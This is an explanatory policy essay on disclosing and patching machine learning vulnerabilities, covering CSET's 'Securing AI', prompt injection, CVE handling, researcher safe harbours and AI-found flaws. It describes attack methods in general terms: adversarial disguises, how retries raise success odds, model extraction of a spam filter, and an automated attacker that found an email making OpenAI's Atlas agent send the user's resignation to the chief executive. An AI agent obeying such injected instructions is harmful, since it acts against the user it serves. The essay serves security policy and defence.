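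Lohn and Hoffman worry that GCHQ's reasoning could apply to a large share of machine learning systems and leave their users unaware of the risk. GCHQ is partly right, because a vendor gains little from a report of one more doctored picture when attackers can make endless others. But its reasoning leaves out the benefits of disclosure other than a patch. A user who learns that a camera system is easy to fool can add another kind of sensor or stop using the system for dangerous tasks.

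### A flaw may exist in only one user's copy

Many systems adapt to the people who use them. A phone's face recognition learns its owner's face, and a network monitor learns what normal activity looks like in one organisation. A deceptive image might therefore unlock one phone but not another of the same model. Similarly, a pattern of behaviour common in one company could let an attacker past that company's monitor but no other.

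Several steps of ordinary patching fail if every user's model is different. The vendor can't tell from a version number which users are vulnerable, and a single patch may not work for all of them. The vendor also can't publish a single hash for users to check that they have the repaired model.

Customised models can still affect one another. As Hoffman describes, a security product may combine updates from many customers' models into one global model, then send that model's updates back to every customer. An attacker who corrupts one customer's copy could affect the rest. If customers all use the same hosted model, a flaw in it affects all of them.

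### Published exploits often fail, but attackers can retry

A proof-of-concept exploit is working attack code that shows a vulnerability can be used. For ordinary software, it usually proves that the attack works under some favourable conditions. Lohn and Hoffman argue that machine learning exploits often prove less, because they assume access that a real attacker would first have to gain. Their example is a pattern painted on a mobile missile launcher to hide it from image recognition software. The disguise can fail if the software recognises the launcher in just one frame, from an angle where the shading is wrong.

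If the disguise works on 99% of frames and the frames are independent, it has about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of working on all 300 frames in ten seconds of video at 30 frames a second. Consecutive frames look alike, so the real chance could be quite different, but even a very good disguise can fail if it has to work on every frame.

By contrast, when an attacker needs just one success, brittleness protects a system only if the attacker can't retry. If an exploit works 1% of the time, 300 attempts give the attacker a 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%, chance of at least one success.

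Detection can limit retries. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, and the defender notices 5% of failed attempts and then shuts the attacker out, the attacker's overall chance of success falls to 0.01 ÷ (1 − 0.99 × 0.95), or about 17%. That protection disappears if the attacker has a copy of the model and can practise on it in private. Hoffman adds that persistent attackers are likely to get past even an accurate detector, but that a real operation requires success at several steps. Malware altered to fool a model often stops working, or another tool catches it.

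According to CSET's summary of Lohn's primer, "Hacking AI", adversaries can easily exploit these vulnerabilities, and "Securing AI" also says that exploitation can be easy. Even so, making an attack is often easier than relying on it. The Healy Hall picture, for example, was fed directly to the model as a file, so no camera, weather or change of angle could spoil the result.

Lohn and Hoffman conclude that publishing exploits is less risky for machine learning than for ordinary software, and they want researchers to do it more. That is reasonable for the missile launcher, whose owner may get only one chance, but much less so for a spam filter or a chatbot, where an attacker can keep trying or improving a published exploit that rarely works. Publication also has a benefit that doesn't depend on brittleness, because a security team with a customised model may have to run the attack to find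 out whether its copy is vulnerable.

### What "Securing AI" recommends

Lohn and Hoffman's two findings are forecasts. They expect patches to be slower and less complete than those for ordinary software. They also expect responsibility to shift from vendors to users, who may need larger security teams and more tests by people who try to break in. Their four recommendations follow from this:

- Improve risk assessment. Ordinary security teams can often install the most important patches with few side effects. Users of machine learning have to decide how much accuracy to give up for security, and which attacks matter most to them.
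- Develop mitigations beyond patches. Examples are independent sensors, processing that cleans inputs before they reach the model, and ways of collecting data that make tampering harder. Lohn and Hoffman also want research on models that perform less well but are highly secure.
- Inform users as well as vendors. A phone's owner decides whether to turn off face unlocking and which data is too sensitive to keep on the phone, so the owner needs to know about the risk.
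- Prioritise proof-of-concept exploits, so that users can test their own systems.

Better mitigations would also strengthen the case for disclosure. Researchers and vendors sometimes keep a flaw secret because no patch is possible, because few users would receive one, or because the software already has other known flaws. None of these reasons justifies secrecy if users can protect themselves in another way.

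### Can prompt injection be patched?

Prompt injection got its name later in 2022, after "Securing AI" came out, so it is a good test of the forecast about patches. It resembles SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form and the database executes them. Developers can stop SQL injection with parameterised queries, which keep the user's text separate from the commands so the database never executes it.

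A language model receives instructions and data as one stream of text and predicts what comes next, as David C explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the NCSC published in December 2025. He concludes that prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the way SQL injection is. Developers can train a model to prioritize their instructions, or mark outside text as data, but these measures only make attacks harder. Blocking known phrases does little, because an attacker can reword an instruction endlessly.

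His main advice is to limit what a successful attack can do. If a model reads email from strangers, for example, it should have no more privileges than those strangers. Developers should also log failed attempts to use tools, because attackers usually have to refine an attack before it works. If the remaining risk is too high, a language model may be the wrong choice. This advice came from a part of GCHQ, so the British policy on secrecy has not prevented public warnings about a class of flaws with no complete fix.

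Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) similarly described the problem as "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". In July 2026 Rescorla wrote that nobody knew how to completely secure AI agents, which are systems that use tools to act for a user. Lohn and Hoffman were right that patches would be imperfect.

They were less right about speed. OpenAI trained a language model to find prompt injections that work against the agent in Atlas, its web browser. The model tests each attack in a simulator and revises it based on the agent's response before using it. In one case, it found an email that made the agent send the user's resignation to the chief executive when the user had asked only for an out-of-office reply. OpenAI then trained the agent to resist the new attacks and gave the updated version to every Atlas user. The company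 published no success rates from before and after the update, so it is hard to say how much safer the agent became.

The automated attacker also weakens the case that exploits are brittle. It can fail many times in the simulator without alerting anyone, and it found attacks that take tens or hundreds of steps. OpenAI's version has access to the agent's private reasoning, which outsiders lack, but someone attacking a downloadable model could practise on a complete copy of it.

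### Who does the fixing now?

The Atlas update counts against the forecast that responsibility would move to users. A vendor that hosts a model can change it for all its customers at once. According to Rescorla, the most capable models as of July 2026 were all closed, so customers could use them only on infrastructure the provider controlled. The vendor can fix flaws in these models more directly than the maker of ordinary software, who has to wait for users to install a patch.

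Even so, OpenAI also asks Atlas users to protect themselves by keeping the agent logged out of sites it doesn't need, checking its requests for confirmation carefully, and giving it narrow tasks. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* argues that the company's comparison of prompt injection with online scams shifts responsibility onto users, because people can learn to recognise scams but it is up to OpenAI to find a technical fix for the agent. This criticism is fair where users cannot judge what the agent has read, but weaker for permissions, because users know better than OpenAI which accounts a task requires.

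Organisations have more to do than individual users, because they decide which files, accounts and programs an agent can reach. In May 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and its international partners called for tighter permissions, stronger monitoring and a more cautious rollout of agents, according to CSO Online's *Security agencies draw red lines around agentic AI deployments* (2026). This supports Lohn and Hoffman's forecast, although they expected users' systems to differ mainly because each model would be customised. With agents, two companies can use the same model and face very different risks because they connect it to different tools.

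The forecast holds best for downloadable models. A provider can't recall a released model or force users to replace it. It can publish a safer version, but users have to learn about it, install it and redo any customisation. They also have to supply any filters the provider would add to a hosted model.

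## Do AI flaws need their own reporting system?

In July 2022, CSET and the Stanford Cyber Policy Center held a workshop on whether the procedures for handling software flaws would also work for AI. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Lohn and colleagues, 2023) reported the results the following April. The 17 authors included people from Microsoft, NVIDIA, DeepMind, the Pentagon's AI office and MITRE, which manages the CVE system. Specialists from OpenAI, Meta and Harvard also attended. The recommendations are those most participants supported, but the authors published no vote counts and warned that they did not necessarily all endorse each one.

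The group saw no need for separate procedures and wanted to extend three existing ones: CVE identifiers, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which rates how severe a flaw is, and CVD. Participants thought these were broad enough for many AI flaws, even though patches are less reliable and models may differ from user to user. They warned companies not to give the work to existing security teams without extra training. Attacks are also hard to define. For example, sunglasses can confuse a face recognition system, but it is unclear whether wearing them counts as an attack.

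Two of the workshop's five organisers had already worked on this idea, so although the workshop put it to a wider group, it was not an independent test. In 2020 Jonathan Spring and colleagues considered how giving CVE numbers to machine learning flaws would change each stage of handling them, from discovery to response. Academics knew about many of these flaws but had no clear way to reach the people running the systems, and Spring's team thought CVE numbers could help connect the two groups. In 2021 Andrew Grotto and James Dempsey argued that too many organisations were adopting AI without understanding its weaknesses. They wanted federal policy on software flaws to cover AI explicitly, and AI policy to cover security.

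It also had little evidence. As of September 2022, Musser and colleagues knew of only one CVE entry about a machine learning model. The flaw let an attacker copy the spam filter in Proofpoint's email product by querying it, then use the copy to find messages that would get through. MITRE had collected 15 case studies of attacks on AI, but only one was a real-world attack of a standard type that researchers study. It involved Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its users, some of whom poisoned it with offensive messages.

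Attacks may have been more common than these low numbers suggest. Participants said that AI flaws attract unusual publicity, which discourages companies from disclosing or even looking for them, and that many security teams wouldn't recognise an attack on a model. Handling one such flaw also didn't show that a system could handle hundreds.

### Should a flaw stay secret if nobody can patch it?

CVD keeps a flaw secret while the vendor prepares a patch. Workshop participants disagreed about what to do when no patch is possible, which Musser and colleagues mention only in their endnotes. One participant thought such flaws could justify more secrecy, because publishing them makes exploitation more likely. Another argued that the secret period is useful mainly because it encourages vendors to write patches, so if no patch is coming, secrecy loses that purpose and prevents users from protecting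 themselves. The group reached no consensus on whether or how to change CVD.

"Securing AI" is much closer to the second view, since Lohn and Hoffman want researchers to inform users as well as vendors and to publish more working exploits. The workshop supported less disclosure. Its minimum standard was that people should generally know when a high-risk AI system, such as one that affects their job or credit, is being used on them. Many participants also wanted designers to disclose trade-offs, such as those between security and accuracy, but many stressed that this did not mean publishing every vulnerability. Lohn is an author of both reports, so the workshop's weaker position may reflect what a larger group could accept.

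Distinguishing warnings from exploits resolves part of the disagreement. A warning that printed patterns can fool face unlocking is useful to phone owners and gives attackers little that they couldn't have guessed. Publishing the pattern itself helps attackers much more, even if some security teams need it for testing. The difficult case is a flaw that users can't mitigate and that even a general warning would reveal. The argument for keeping such a flaw secret is strong until someone else finds it.

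### Does anti-hacking law cover attacks on models?

The main American anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), makes it illegal to take information from a computer without authorisation or by exceeding authorised access. Many attacks on models don't require unauthorised access. Someone who puts a sticker on a stop sign to fool a self-driving car doesn't access the car's computer, and someone who copies a public model by asking it questions may be authorised to use it. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people who are allowed to use a system do not exceed authorised access merely by using its information in ways the terms of service forbid.

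Another part of the Act bans sending code, commands or information that damages a computer without authorisation. It defines damage to include any impairment to the integrity of data or a system, so it might cover some data poisoning. Musser and colleagues preferred to leave such questions to the courts and advised against a new law. The CFAA has long been controversial because it can put researchers who probe systems in good faith at legal risk, and a ban on "AI hacking" could be just as broad. Such a ban would also have to distinguish attacks from harmless acts that can confuse a model, such as wearing sunglasses. Other laws already cover much of the harm. For example, prosecutors could charge someone whose sticker caused a crash with endangerment, and someone who tricked a model for money with wire fraud.

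The group asked regulators to explain how AI flaws fit within their existing powers and to set minimum security standards. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) already takes action against companies that fail to protect customer data with "reasonable" measures. It could plausibly also act against a company that deploys a model with well-known weaknesses or exaggerates its robustness. But the FTC's authority over security is uncertain, and lawsuits have done little to clarify companies' duties because courts almost never decide cybersecurity cases on their merits.

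Researchers who test AI still have only patchy protection. In May 2022 the Justice Department told its lawyers to decline CFAA cases against good-faith security research, but companies can still sue researchers or close their accounts. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* notes that leading AI companies' terms of service prohibit outside research on safety and trustworthiness. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed a letter in March 2024 asking for a safe harbour, meaning a promise not to punish good-faith testing.

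The US Copyright Office later considered whether AI testers needed an exemption from section 1201 of copyright law, which restricts breaking digital locks. It granted none because it found that the section does not apply to several common testing methods. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* points out that other methods may still be risky. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs programmes that pay researchers for finding flaws, launched a standard safe harbour for AI research, according to SiliconANGLE's *HackerOne launches Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor* (2026). The framework is voluntary, so it helps only with companies that adopt it.

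### Sharing information and building better tools

Several workshop participants from industry and government said they would benefit from regular exchanges about attacks on AI, but there was no trusted forum for them. The workshop's proposals ranged from informal meetings to a permanent organisation. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI information sharing and analysis centre, though it is unclear whether one is operating. In July 2026 the administration announced Gold Eagle, a scheme to coordinate the handling of vulnerabilities, but it mainly deals with flaws that AI finds in other software.

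The other recommendations address the shortage of practical tools. One participant said that a developer can add a model to a product with two lines of code but may need hundreds to defend it. The group therefore asked the government to fund open-source security tools. It also wanted security specialists to work with academics, who often design attacks that require unrealistic access, such as control over individual pixels.

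Finally, the group asked policymakers to go beyond writing standards and provide test beds and audits for a few high-risk uses. It cited as an example the government's voluntary test for face recognition software, which developers can use to check for bias. Repeated tests would also show whether products were becoming more secure, which a count of reported flaws can't do.

### Flaws that are not security flaws

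Some workshop participants thought AI vulnerabilities were in some ways more like algorithmic bias than like software bugs. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) goes much further, proposing a parallel reporting system for "flaws", which it defines as unexpected behaviour outside a model's intent and scope. The existing CVE system covers weaknesses that harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. A hiring model that discriminates against a group may harm none of these, so the people it harms have no equivalent place to report it.

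Under their scheme, the vendor first publishes a detailed model card, a document that states what the model is for, how well it should perform and which problems the vendor doesn't intend to fix. Someone who finds a flaw submits the inputs and outputs that show it, and software checks that the behaviour can be reproduced. The vendor then accepts or rejects the report. The reporter can appeal a rejection to an independent panel, which may examine the vendor's confidential data.

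The scheme has to allow for models making mistakes. Suppose a vendor promises in a card that its malware detector will miss no more than 10% of malicious files. A list of 50 missed files doesn't prove that the vendor broke this promise, because the reporter may have left out thousands that the detector caught. A random sample of 1,000 malicious files with 200 misses would be strong evidence. A simple recipe for hiding any file from the detector would also be worth reporting.

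The main weakness is that vendors write the cards. Under one sample scope statement, a language model has no protections and prompt injections are out of scope, so a vendor that promises very little would be responsible for few flaws. Cattell and colleagues partly address this with a "common use" clause, which would extend the card to uses that become widespread even if the vendor didn't plan for them.

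In 2025, Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed three measures for general-purpose AI: standard flaw reports, company disclosure programmes that legally protect outside researchers, and a centre to coordinate reports among everyone affected. The centre would be useful because a prompt that defeats one company's safeguards may also work on its competitors' models, and a private report to one company leaves the others exposed.

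Vendors' policies suggest that these proposals address a real gap. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined 264 AI vendors and found that 36% had no channel for reporting flaws. Only 18% mentioned AI flaws in their policies. Vendors usually accepted reports of model extraction (90%) and prompt injection (71%), but less often accepted reports of harmful outputs (45%) or jailbreaks, which make a model ignore its safety rules (27%). Yet most of the public incidents the team compared with these policies involved unsafe content. Extending CVD may be enough for attacks on confidentiality or integrity, but it leaves out much of what users complain about.

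### CVE numbers for AI products

The CVE Program has mostly followed the workshop's approach. It formed an AI working group in August 2024, according to Zafran's *No CVE, No Problem*. The group concluded early on that a prompt injection that merely gets past a filter generally should not receive a CVE number, but one that exposes personal data could. In October 2025 the group gave the CVE Board a draft guide and said that most problems arise in applications that use AI models, not in the models themselves (CVE Board, 2025).

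NVIDIA, which sells AI chips and software, similarly argues that individual models usually should not get CVE numbers because the real vulnerabilities are in the frameworks and applications around them. The company makes some of that software, but it also has an interest in how the rules treat models.

A prompt injection flaw in GitLab, a software development platform, shows how the system can work. According to the record published by CIRCL, a researcher reported the flaw through GitLab's bug bounty programme on HackerOne, and GitLab fixed it in versions 17.6.5, 17.7.4 and 17.8.2. The record puts the flaw in a weakness category created for language model prompts, but an administrator can handle it like any other software flaw by checking the version number and installing the update. The language model itself may still be open to prompt injection.

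Counts of AI-related CVEs can therefore give the wrong impression. In *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem*, a report from the security company Trend Micro, Girnus, Ciancaglini and colleagues counted 6,086 from 2018 to 2025. More than half (3,127) involve graphics processors and related hardware and software, and 1,624 involve machine learning frameworks. Even the 876 under "AI model security" include flaws in the software that runs models. The categories overlap, so readers can't tell from them how many flaws are in models. Among the 664 entries with a recorded type of weakness, the most common type is cross-site scripting, a long-standing kind of website flaw.

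The same count includes 1,112 CVEs from 2018 to 2021, whereas in September 2022 Musser and colleagues knew of only one CVE about a model. Nearly all the difference comes from what each team counted. In *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, Maugeri (2025) used AI agents to sort about 128,000 CVEs from 2021 to 2025. About 1.05% were ordinary flaws in the AI supply chain, and 0.52%, or roughly 670, involved attacks on AI itself. The second figure is a better estimate of how often the CVE system handles such attacks, but it isn't a count of flaws in models, because an attack such as prompt injection can depend on a flaw in the application.

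### When AI finds the flaws

The CVE system now faces a more immediate problem, because AI is finding flaws in ordinary software faster than people can check and fix them. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, in which about 50 partners used its Claude Mythos Preview model to look for flaws in important software. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by 22 May, outside firms and the company had assessed 1,752 findings that the model rated high or critical, and confirmed 1,587 as real. Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 high- or critical-severity flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had patched 75.

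Anthropic (2026) gives the following totals for open-source software on 2 November, covering all levels of severity and all its models:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---:|
| Possible flaws | 37,966 |
| Reviews by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Real flaws, according to those firms | 6,009 |
| Reports to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Replies from maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patches | 629 |

The firms confirmed 94% of the findings they reviewed, but maintainers had patched only about 12% of those reported to them. The two percentages cover different sets of findings, because 3,225 of the reports went directly to maintainers without the same outside check and may include false alarms. Some of the confirmed flaws were also duplicates or problems that maintainers were unlikely to fix. Maintainers will have had little time to patch recently reported flaws, and users may not have installed the patches that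 exist.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) criticised Anthropic in June for releasing so few details and expecting people to trust it. Anthropic publishes a hash of each finding's details and reveals the details after the disclosure period ends, so anyone can then check that it hasn't changed them. This is a useful compromise between secrecy and openness, but until the details are released, nobody can tell from the hash whether the flaw is real.

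Maintainers are often volunteers, and several asked Anthropic to slow down. At a forum held by the CVE Program (2026) in July, participants complained of duplicate reports, false alarms and invented flaws. One speaker, Jerry Gamblin, objected to talk of a catastrophe, arguing that a longer list of named flaws does not mean greater danger. CyberScoop's *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs* (2026) cites an analysis by the security firm VulnCheck that supports his point. It found that flaws discovered by AI were no more or less likely than others to be exploited in the first half of 2026.

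The CVE Program has also designed a six-month pilot in which leading AI companies could assign CVE numbers to flaws they find. The *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* would require people to validate the findings and the companies to propose a fix or mitigation where feasible. This could reduce the work for maintainers, but it would not give them more time to test and release patches.

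In CyberScoop's *Why blocking AI models won’t stop the cyber threats they create* (2026), Ji and Lohn argue that AI companies can help find flaws and write patches, but that it is harder to make sure the patches work and install them without disrupting important systems. Power and water systems, for example, may be fragile and short of staff, and they have to keep running. Ji and Lohn want the government to lead this work because companies have incentives to limit their liability and protect their reputations rather than to secure the country. They also say that federal cuts to the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, left a gap that AI companies have been filling.

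The Glasswing figures support part of this argument because they show a bottleneck after discovery, but much of it comes before patches are deployed, while people are still checking reports and preparing fixes. Who owns the code also affects how quickly flaws are patched. Anthropic reported that business customers had used another of its models to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, largely because they were fixing their own software.

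Other evidence also suggests that deployment is too slow. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* (2026) cites data showing that the median time to fully resolve flaws that CISA lists as already under attack rose from 32 to 43 days. On average, attackers now exploit flaws less than a day after disclosure. Gold Eagle, announced six days before Ji and Lohn's op-ed, gives the government a larger role in coordination and reportedly uses the disclosure platform built at Carnegie Mellon. But public accounts don't cover how it will validate patches or help organisations that can't afford to install them.
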